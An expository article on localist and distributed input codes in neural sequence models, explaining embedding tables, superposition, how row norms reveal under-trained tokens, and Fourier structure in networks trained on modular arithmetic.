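# Localist and Distributed Input Representations in Neural Sequence Models and What They Reveal about a Trained Network

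## One-hot inputs, embedding tables and distributed codes

Neural networks that process sequences, such as the language models behind chatbots, compute with numbers, so each symbol in a text must first be converted into numbers. Designers can give every symbol its own input unit, assign every symbol a fixed vector before training, or have the network learn the vectors during training. The choice matters a good deal to anyone trying to explain what a trained network has learned, because a pattern inside the network may come from the training data, from the numbers the designer supplied, or from the method used to analyze it.

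An input sequence is made up of tokens, which are symbols from a finite list called the vocabulary. A token can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, splits "the cat sat on the mat" into six word tokens and adds that practical systems use smaller pieces. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) gives "ed" as an example of such a piece. Splitting text into tokens already provides the network with some structure. If "walked" and "jumped" both end in the token "ed", the network did not have to learn that the two words share an ending.

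Each token has an ID, a whole number from 1 to the vocabulary size $V$. The ID is only a label, so giving it to a network as a quantity would impose a meaningless ordering on the tokens and treat token 8 as twice token 4.

### Localist and distributed codes

A one-hot vector represents a token without implying any order among vocabulary items. It has one entry per item, all zero except for a single 1 that marks the current token, so the third token in a vocabulary of four is (0, 0, 1, 0). *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) begins its formal description of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with this vector.

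The one-hot vector is the simplest case of a much older idea, the local (or "localist") representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definitions. In a local representation, one computing element stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

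Whether a network uses a localist code depends on how many different stimuli a single unit responds to, not on how many units are active. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* points out that a localist network can keep several copies of the unit for one category. *A theory of the brain* collects definitions from several authors, who agree that an observer can interpret a localist unit by itself but learns little from a unit in a distributed code without knowing what the other units are doing. Hinton and colleagues called the localist unit a "handle", meaning something a theorist can attach a name to.

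### A table lookup is a matrix multiplication

In most language models the next object after the token ID is an embedding table, a matrix $E$ with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $i$, written $E_i$, is the vector that stands for token $i$. Software fetches the row by its number. Multiplying the one-hot vector $e_i$ by the table gives the same answer:

$$e_i^\top E=\sum_{k=1}^{V}(e_i)_k\,E_k=E_i$$

Every term in the sum except the $i$-th is multiplied by zero. A lookup is therefore a linear layer without a bias, applied to a one-hot input, and *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) describes it this way. If no two rows are equal, the step is also one-to-one, so the vector still identifies the token.

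Programmers prefer the lookup because it takes less computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives $nVd$ operations for the multiplication and $nd$ for the lookup, where $n$ is the number of input tokens, $V$ the vocabulary size and $d$ the number of columns in the table. For a small model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 4,096 columns, the multiplication takes about 131 million multiplications per token, while the lookup copies 4,096 numbers. Press's illustrative figures for the largest models of 2025 are a vocabulary of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and 16,000 to 20,000 columns, although companies do not disclose the real ones.

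The matrix form also shows how the table learns. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training error with respect to the vector that the table delivers at position $t$, that is, the direction in which a small change to that vector raises the error fastest. The gradient for the whole table is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E}=\sum_t x_t\,g_t^\top$$

where $x_t$ is the one-hot vector at position $t$. Each one-hot vector sends its gradient to a single row. A token that never occurs in the training text keeps the row it started with, apart from side effects such as weight decay, and unless the model uses the same table again at its output.

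In most modern language models, the token ID is a localist representation and the embedding it selects is a distributed one. The output is localist again, since it is a list of $V$ scores, one for each possible next token.

### Three kinds of input

When one-hot units feed trained weights, the designer specifies only that the symbols differ. Any similarity between two symbols in the network must come from training, the random initial weights, or tokenization.

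A fixed embedding is a table of token vectors set before training and never updated. The vectors may be random, come from another model, or follow a rule such as writing the token ID in binary. Training still updates the weights after the table, but it doesn't change how similar the vectors are to one another.

The remaining case is a continuous input with no fixed code. This is usually a learned embedding, whose table entries change during training along with the rest of the network. Meyer and colleagues describe a freer form, the "soft" prompt, which is a sequence of arbitrary vectors that need not match any token's entry in the embedding table. They contrast it with a "hard" prompt, which is a sequence of tokens. In cramming, for instance, an optimizer searches for a few such arbitrary vectors that make a model reproduce a chosen text.

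### Four words under two codes

If a vocabulary contains only the words cat, dog, eat and run, their one-hot vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The vectors of two different words never have a 1 in the same place, so their dot product is 0. Their difference has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{1^2+(-1)^2}=\sqrt2$.

A dense code could represent the same words in two dimensions, with the invented vectors cat = (4, 1), dog = (4, 2), eat = (1, 4) and run = (2, 4).

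| Pair | One-hot dot product | One-hot distance | Dense dot product | Dense distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 18 | 1.00 |
| eat, run | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 18 | 1.00 |
| dog, run | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 16 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| cat, run | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 12 | √13 ≈ 3.61 |
| dog, eat | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 12 | √13 ≈ 3.61 |
| cat, eat | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 8 | √18 ≈ 4.24 |

In the dense code, the nouns are close to each other, and so are the verbs, before the network has processed any sentences. The code also contains similarities that may be unintended. For example, dog is closer to run than cat is, and the dot product of cat with dog (18) is larger than that of cat with itself (17) because dog is the longer vector.

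These numbers affect learning from the first step. Suppose a single linear unit computes $y=w\cdot x$, and one training step on the word cat adds $\eta\delta\,x_{\text{cat}}$ to the weights, where $\delta$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. The output for any word $j$ then changes by $\eta\delta\,(x_{\text{cat}}\cdot x_j)$. Under the one-hot code, only the output for cat changes. Under the dense code, the output changes by $17\eta\delta$ for cat, $18\eta\delta$ for dog, $12\eta\delta$ for run and $8\eta\delta$ for eat.

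Hinton and colleagues explained the same effect with apes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and gorillas have a similar pattern, its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, that estimate falls, provided all the apes share one part of their patterns and differ in the rest. In a localist network, learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. Automatic generalization comes with interference between unrelated items. Orthogonal patterns, such as one-hot vectors, have dot products of zero with one another, which removes both the interference and the generalization.

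The dense code also limits which groups of words a single unit can separate. The line from cat to run crosses the line from dog to eat, so no straight boundary can put cat and run on one side and dog and eat on the other. A unit with one-hot inputs can separate these pairs with the weights (1, 0, 0, 1), and it can separate any other grouping of the four words just as easily.

The similarities in the table come from the placement of the vectors. Spreading a word over many units does not create similarity by itself, as the following code shows: cat = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), dog = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), eat = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and run = ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Every unit is active for every word, and no unit means anything alone. But all the dot products between different words are still 0 and all the distances are still √2, because this is the one-hot code after a rotation.

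### Where the input enters

A recurrent network goes through a sequence one token at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of internal activations, from each step to the next. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, stress that the state depends only on the current input and the previous state, yet can hold information from far back. In the simplest version the update is

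$$h_t=\tanh\left(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W_h$ and $W_x$ are trained matrices, $b$ is a trained bias, and $\tanh$ maps each number to between −1 and 1. The input enters only through the term $W_x x_t$.

If $x_t$ is one-hot, the term $W_x x_t$ is one column of $W_x$. The columns of $W_x$ therefore serve as an embedding table with as many dimensions as the network has hidden units. If the network has a separate embedding table $E$, the term becomes $W_xE^\top e_i$. The product $W_xE^\top$ then serves the same purpose, but its rank cannot exceed the embedding dimension $d$. With either input, the network learns a vector for each token.

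With a fixed table, by contrast, multiplying the codes by $W_x$ preserves their linear relations, whatever values $W_x takes in training. In the two-dimensional code above, eat equals −3.5 times cat plus 3.75 times dog. The vectors that reach the hidden units satisfy the same equation after any amount of training, and only the later nonlinear steps can change this relation.

A transformer has no state that passes from step to step. It keeps one vector for each position, and its attention layers mix information between positions. Stack the $n$ vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. One attention head, the basic unit of such a layer, computes

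$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}+M\right)XW_V$$

The trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ (for "query", "key" and "value") each have $d_h$ columns. The mask $M$ stops each position from using later tokens. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the value vectors.

The input $X$ appears three times. In the first layer $X=TE$, where the rows of $T$ are one-hot vectors. If we ignore position information and the rescaling known as layer normalization, the score between token $i$ and token $j$ is $E_iW_QW_K^\top E_j^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, which depends only on those two tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write tokens as one-hot vectors in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from Anthropic, because the product $EW_QW_K^\top E^\top$ then becomes a table with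 a row and a column for every vocabulary item.

In later layers $X$ is the residual stream, which is the sum, at each position, of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The embedding stays in that sum unless some layer subtracts it, but it shares the vector space with those outputs.

### Composition and superposition

The word "distributed" covers more than one arrangement, and the best-known illustration comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In 1989 he described four ways to code sixteen stimuli (four shapes in four colours) using neurons that are either on or off. Olah (2023) explains these codes in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic.

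The local code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. It is very flexible, although it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at once without ambiguity, and a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles.

The semi-local code has four neurons for shape and four for colour, and a red circle activates one of each. Eight neurons are now enough, and anything the network learns about red applies to every red shape. But a red circle beside a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle.

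Thorpe's highly distributed code gives each of the 16 stimuli its own pattern over four neurons, which is enough because $2^4=16$. It can represent only one stimulus at a time, and in general no weighted sum of the four neurons identifies a colour or a shape. His semi-distributed code lies in between. It still represents a stimulus by combining a shape and a colour, but each colour or shape is a pattern over several neurons, so neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

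Olah proposes that these codes vary in two separate respects, composition and superposition, though they could also be ordered from least to most distributed. Composition means describing an item by independent features that combine, as in the semi-local code. Superposition means storing more items or features than there are dimensions by using overlapping patterns, and the four-neuron code is the extreme case.

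A group of neurons can represent more features if fewer of them can occur together. With $m$ on-off neurons there are $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent up to $2^m$ items. Eight neurons can therefore represent 8 freely combining features or 256 mutually exclusive items. If at most two features occur together, the limit is 22 features, which need 1 + 22 + 231 = 254 of the 256 patterns, while 23 features would need 277. These counts are only upper limits, and recovering the features from a pattern may take a nonlinear step.

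Small trained networks show this trade-off. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important as perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

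An embedding table usually combines both properties. A table with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 columns cannot give every token an independent direction, so the tokens are in superposition, just as the four words were in two dimensions. The table may also contain directions that represent shared properties; Olah mentions gender and plural as the classic finding. Superposition of tokens causes few problems at the input, because each position holds exactly one token, with no others to interfere. The overlap begins to matter in a hidden state or a residual stream, where traces of many tokens coexist.

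Olah sets aside rotation, as in the ½(1, 1, 1, 1) code, as a third and trivial sense of "distributed", though it is less trivial for someone inspecting a network. Elhage and colleagues note in the superposition paper that applying an arbitrary invertible transformation to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. Column 417 of a learned table therefore has no special status, unlike entry 417 of a one-hot vector, which the designer assigned to one particular token.

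### The code at the input and the code inside

An observer cannot infer the hidden layers' code from the input code alone. A localist input can lead to distributed hidden states, as in the network that the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman trained on one-hot words in 1990. Conversely, a network with dense inputs may form a hidden unit that responds to one recognizable thing, though psychologists have long disputed how often this happens and what such a unit would prove.

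Reading weights is one of three ways to inspect a network. It means examining the trained numbers, such as the columns of $W_x$ or the rows of $E$, without running the network. With one-hot inputs, the weights leaving each input unit belong to one named token.

Researchers read hidden states by running the network on chosen sequences, recording $h_t$ or the residual stream, and looking for structure in the recorded vectors. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from these vectors. Olah uses Thorpe's local code to warn about probes. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on that code by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although the code contains no feature for red. The same holds for any one-hot input. A linear probe can recover every property that depends only on the token's identity, because it can assign each token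 any score. Its success then reflects the labels and the probe, and isn't evidence that the code contains a feature for the property.

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. Many attribution methods start from the gradient with respect to the input. Training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, because the text is fixed, but *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) gives attribution and adversarial attacks as reasons to keep it. This gradient equals $Eg_t$, which contains $V$ numbers, one for every item in the vocabulary, including tokens that don't appear at position $t$. For a soft prompt, the gradient is just $g_t$, which contains $d$ numbers, one for each coordinate of the prompt vector, and these coordinates don't correspond to individual tokens.

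## What can be read from a learned embedding table

Training updates a learned embedding table row by row, and each row depends on where its token occurred in the training text. Checking rows separately can therefore reveal tokens that rarely or never appeared there. The meaning of a well-trained row is much harder to determine, because its numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes and the pattern the network uses may appear only across many rows.

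### How training changes a row

The gradient for the whole table, as given earlier, is $\sum_t x_t\,g_t^\top$. Its row for token $i$ adds up the gradients $g_t$ from the positions where that token occurs, because the entry $(x_t)_i$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial E_i}=\sum_t (x_t)_i\,g_t=\sum_{t:\ \text{token } i \text{ at } t} g_t$$

In "the cat sat on the mat", the row for "the" receives the gradient $g_1+g_5$ and the row for "cat" receives $g_2$. The row for "dog" receives no gradient, even though "dog" and "cat" have similar meanings.

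The network's response to "dog" can still change, because the weights after the table change. Suppose the next layer multiplies each row by a matrix $W$, and let $G_j$ be the gradient with respect to the product $E_jW$. If "dog" is token $i$ and doesn't occur, one small step of size $\eta$ changes its product by approximately

$$\Delta(E_iW)\approx-\eta\sum_j (E_i\cdot E_j)\,G_j$$

As in the four-word example, training on another word affects "dog" in proportion to the dot product of the two words' input vectors. Different one-hot vectors have a dot product of zero, so training on other words leaves the weights for "dog" unchanged.

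Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta_t$ and decay strength $\lambda$, a row that never receives a gradient has the length

$$\|E_i^{(T)}\|=\|E_i^{(0)}\|\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

after $T$ steps. For a token that appears in a batch with probability $p_i$, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, multiply the gradient part of the expected update by $p_i$ but leave the decay part whole. Decay therefore has more influence on rare tokens. Optimizers such as Adam, which carry over part of earlier gradients, can also keep moving a row for a while after its token last occurred.

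In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small models whose vocabularies included 500 tokens that never occurred in training. After 3,000 steps with $\eta=0.003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the rows for those tokens had shrunk to about 41% of their original length, as predicted. The rows kept their normal scale when the researchers turned off decay for the table or used the same table for input and output.

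Sharing the table helps because the output layer updates every row at every step. The score for token $j$ is the dot product of the final hidden vector $h_t$ with row $E_j$. If the model gives token $j$ the probability $p_t(j)$, and $y_t(j)$ is 1 when $j$ really comes next and 0 otherwise, the output contributes

$$\sum_t\bigl(p_t(j)-y_t(j)\bigr)\,h_t$$

to the gradient for that row. For a token that never occurs, $y_t(j)$ is always 0, so each step pushes the row away from a positively weighted sum of hidden vectors. This lowers the token's score but teaches the model nothing about how people use the token. All absent tokens also get pushed in roughly the same direction.

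### Finding under-trained tokens

Tokens can be missing from the training text because developers usually build the vocabulary separately, often from different data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the two effects above to find such tokens. For models with separate input and output tables, they looked for short input rows. For models with a shared table, they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows pointing in a similar direction.

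They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary, leaving out those that ordinary text cannot produce or that stand for incomplete characters. The test prompts would lead a model to repeat a normal token with high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Shared table | Tested | Confirmed |
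|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | No | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 800 |

The differences come partly from the training text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but its training data probably differs more from the text used to build that tokenizer than GPT-2's does. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the paper its title, failed the test in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Few tokens fail in GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model. Many more fail in OLMo, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer.

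OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measures, computed from the model's embedding table, with actual token counts. The measures correlated strongly with the counts across ten orders of magnitude. When they tested 49,575 tokens instead of only the top 2%, the number of failures rose from 175 to 191, so the top 2% had missed only 16.

In the latest large audit of near-zero input rows, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues examined 291 collections of published model weights. They looked for input rows shorter than $10^{-6}$ whose tokens ordinary text can produce, and found them in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table. The affected tokens included pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Among 979 sampled tokens with near-zero input rows, 92% had output rows of a fairly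 normal length, so checking only the output table would have missed most of them.

Such rows can also disrupt later training. When the researchers trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, gradients from these tokens grew so large that a standard safeguard set the whole update to zero on about 20% of steps.

For the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, Liu and colleagues checked 251 near-zero rows against a sample of 364 million training tokens. None of the 251 tokens occurred in the sample, and every token that did occur had a row length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than 0.01% of the training text, so this alone doesn't prove that the 251 tokens never occurred in training. The row lengths are better evidence, because 250 of the 251 lie between $3.23\times10^{-12}$ and $3.50\times10^{-12}$, about what decay over the whole training run would produce in a row that received no gradient.

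### How much a row's length shows

A very short row is good evidence that a token had little or no training, but length is a poor guide to how often a trained token occurred. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined the single-byte tokens in four open models. Of the 256 possible bytes, 13 cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. Among the non-ASCII bytes, exactly those 13 had rows far shorter than trained ones in all four models.

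Three other bytes never appeared in the 540 MB of public text that the researchers used for comparison, yet their rows looked trained in every model. This suggests that the training data contained those bytes even though the sample did not.

Estimating frequencies worked less well. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the typical row length rose from 0.78 for rare tokens to 1.11 for common ones, then fell to 1.05 for the most common. Estimates of byte frequency from row length were within about 12% of the text-based estimate for one model, within a factor of 4 for Qwen3.8-27B, and too low by a factor of 50 to 60 for the other two models. Developers may also edit a table by hand. In MiniCPM5-2B, 478 reserved rows have a length of exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that somebody set them to zero.

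In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 very short rows in the embedding tables of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, mostly for reserved tokens and bytes that cannot occur in valid text. But some rare phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had longer rows than ordinary tokens, and the models often failed to translate them. A commenter warned that several factors affect row length, and that Finke's weight-decay explanation assumes separate input and output tables.

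Counts of "glitch tokens", which cause strange outputs, vary widely because researchers define them differently. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length in characters. By this definition, Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 glitch tokens, or 11.86% of its vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The larger figures are not counts of untrained rows, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

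### Why coordinates and neighbours can mislead

Even in a well-trained row, a single coordinate usually stands for nothing in particular, because of the freedom to transform a table that Elhage and colleagues pointed out. In symbols, for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(ER)(R^{-1}W)=EW$$

where $E$ is the table and $W$ the next weights. Adam adjusts each coordinate separately, so training may favour some axes, but the function does not require it to.

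The same change can alter which words are close together. In the earlier two-dimensional code, a unit with weights (1, −1) gives cat, dog, eat and run the outputs 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the sign of its output separates nouns from verbs. Replacing each vector $(x,y)$ by $(x,\,6x+4y)$ and the unit's weights by (2.5, −0.25) leaves these outputs unchanged.

| Word | Old vector | New vector | Output, old and new |
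|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (4, 28) | 3 |
| dog | (4, 2) | (4, 32) | 2 |
| eat | (1, 4) | (1, 22) | −3 |
| run | (2, 4) | (2, 28) | −2 |

The outputs are identical, but the nearest neighbour of cat has changed from dog, at a distance of 1, to run, at a distance of 2. Dog is now 4 away. A list of nearest neighbours from the second table would wrongly suggest that the network now confuses nouns with verbs.

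In a transformer, multiplying the embeddings by a matrix $R$ would require a matching change in every layer that reads from or writes to the residual stream. If the input and output share a table, the output score $h_tE_j^\top$ becomes $h_tRR^\top E_j^\top$, which equals the original for all hidden vectors only if $RR^\top$ is the identity. $R$ must then be a rotation or a reflection, and both preserve distances and angles. Rescaling each vector by its length, as many transformers do, imposes the same limit if we ignore the learned scale factors for individual coordinates. Neighbours are therefore better evidence in these models than in a network where a freely trained linear layer follows the table.

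Even then, two rows may be close for reasons unrelated to meaning. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 models, which use a shared table, the rows of unused tokens are more alike than those of used ones. This is consistent with the output layer pushing them all in the same direction. *MUTANT* (2025) finds likely under-trained tokens by adding dummy tokens that never occur in training and listing the nearest neighbours of their average row. Someone who looks up the neighbours of a rare word could easily get a list of other rare words and mistake them for words with a shared meaning.

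Linear relations between rows are more reliable evidence than individual coordinates because they survive any invertible linear change of axes. For example, a row that is the sum of two others remains their sum. Wave patterns across the rows also survive, and researchers have used them to interpret the embedding tables of networks trained on modular arithmetic.

### Waves in a table for addition

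In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They input each number as a one-hot vector, which does not encode numerical order, and the model learned an embedding table with 128 columns. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

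To find waves, the researchers applied a Fourier transform down the table, from token 0 to token 112, and measured the total strength of each frequency across all 128 columns. Rotating the axes doesn't change these strengths, and no invertible change of axes can make an absent frequency appear. Only six frequencies had significant strength, and later parts of the network appeared to use five of them. The sixth suggests that a table can contain structure that contributes little to the network's answer.

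For a frequency $k$, the table supplies the sine and cosine of $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $a$ is the number. Later layers combine the two inputs with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The score for a possible answer $c$ is then approximately a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. These terms all reach their maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, and they partly cancel when it is wrong. Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by removing the five frequencies, which reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved it.

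### Multiplication and the order of the rows

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a similar transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found that the same method had seemed to fail for multiplication because the tokens were listed in numerical order. Using that order, earlier researchers had found that the learned tables used all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm.

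Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 112. A network can therefore multiply with the clock method for addition if its table contains waves that are functions of the logarithm instead of the number.

A smaller case shows how well the wrong order can hide a wave. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. In numerical order, one column of an ideal table would look like this:

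| Token $a$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log_3(a)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| $\cos(2\pi\log_3(a)/6)$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The values jump up and down. In order of the logarithm, the same six values form one complete cosine wave:

| Token $a$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log_3(a)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $\cos(2\pi\log_3(a)/6)$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

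For instance, 2 and 5 can be multiplied modulo 7 by adding their logarithms, which are also 2 and 5. The sum is 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 1 is 3, and 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

A single row has no visible structure in either order. It contains one point from each of the waves, so the row for token 5 might hold 0.5 from this column and −0.87 from the matching sine. An inspector can judge from one row whether a token was trained at all, but needs the other rows, in the right order, to see what the network learned about it.

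When the tokens in Nguyen's trained table were ordered by logarithm instead of numerically, the table had four strong Fourier frequencies. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The reordering also changed the results for the hidden layer, where the number of neurons with over 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency rose from none to 496 of 512.

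Reordering tokens carries a risk, because sorting can make any column of numbers look smooth. Nguyen's order, however, comes from the task, and it simplifies the whole table and nearly all the neurons. Using a generator other than 3 would relabel the frequencies but not change their number. Nguyen also found the pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of training runs with different random starts for 113. The evidence is less direct than for addition because it rests on patterns in the weights and activations rather than on the effects of removing frequencies.

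Single coordinates can be readable when one-hot inputs feed nonlinear units directly. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, with 512 hidden neurons, to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights, listed from token 0 to token 22, followed a single cosine wave almost perfectly. The change-of-axes argument doesn't apply here because each neuron passes its own sum through the nonlinearity, so mixing the sums of several neurons beforehand would generally change the function the network computes.

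### Learned tables and delayed generalization

These networks often answer every training example correctly long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. AlquBoj and colleagues argue that the embedding table contributes to the delay. They trained simple feed-forward networks on arithmetic modulo 97, with and without a learned table.

Without an embedding table, accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together for addition, but the network never generalized on multiplication. With a table, it generalized on both tasks. The paper's text reports delayed generalization for multiplication, while the caption of its accuracy plots reports it for both tasks.

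The version without a table, though, received the numbers themselves rather than one-hot vectors, so its input for 8 was twice its input for 4. That input supplies the numerical order, which helps with addition but apparently not with multiplication. One-hot inputs or a random initial table give the network no such order. Adding modulo 96 and multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are then the same problem with different labels, because the discrete logarithm converts the multiplication into the addition.

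The experiment therefore compares learned vectors with numerical inputs. It cannot show what a separate embedding table adds to one-hot inputs, where the first weight matrix already serves as an embedding table. He et al. used one-hot inputs, held back some pairs for testing, and found that the network memorized first and generalized later, so a separate table isn't necessary for the delay.

A separate table may still affect how long the delay lasts. Its gradient depends on the weights after it, and their gradient depends on the table, so slow progress in one can hold back the other. When AlquBoj and colleagues raised the table's learning rate to ten times that of the other weights, the networks generalized sooner on all four arithmetic datasets tested. Spreading the tokens evenly over the training pairs also generally sped up generalization, although the advantage shrank with large batches.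 When some tokens were much rarer than others, the networks fitted the training pairs but did worse on new ones.

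## Fixed embeddings: random vectors, pretrained vectors and binary codes

The similarities between the rows of a fixed embedding table depend entirely on how the designer built the table. Random vectors have almost no similarity to one another, pretrained vectors have similarities learned from another body of text, and the overlaps between binary codes depend on how the tokens are numbered.

### Random vectors

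A table of random vectors gives each token an identity and very little else. To see why, take two independent random vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the axes changes no dot products, so we can choose axes in which $v=(1,0,\dots,0)$. The dot product is then just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

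$$\mathbb E\left[(u\cdot v)^2\right]=\mathbb E\left[u_1^2\right]=\frac1d$$

The dot product is negative as often as positive, and its typical size (the root mean square) is $1/\sqrt d$. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) uses the same symmetry argument. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows that the dot products follow a normal curve for large $d$, so about 95% of them are within $2/\sqrt d$ of zero.

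| Dimensions | Typical size of dot product | Typical distance from a right angle | 95% of pairs lie within | Most extreme pair among 50,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 5.7° | ±0.20 | about 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.8° | ±0.06 | about 0.19 |

The last column is much larger because 50,000 vectors form 1.25 billion pairs, and a few of those are close by chance. A list of nearest neighbours from a random table will always contain some apparent matches for this reason. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of these extreme angles.

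With random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, a training step on one word changes a linear unit's output for another word by about 3% as much as for the trained word, and with a random sign. Any two random vectors therefore behave much like one-hot vectors, but the small overlaps add up over many tokens. If a single linear unit stores an independent value of +1 or −1 for each of $n$ tokens by summing their signed $d$-dimensional vectors, it returns each value with an error of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the error is about 7, which is much larger than the value itself. This error also limits associative memories built on random embeddings.

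Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, measured how much worse language models perform when they have to work with a random embedding table. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. When training could change the table, perplexity was 56.37 with small random starting vectors and 54.43 with word2vec vectors pretrained on other text. When the table was frozen, perplexity was 78.68 with random vectors and 60.23 with word2vec. Freezing the table widened the gap from about 2 points to about 18.

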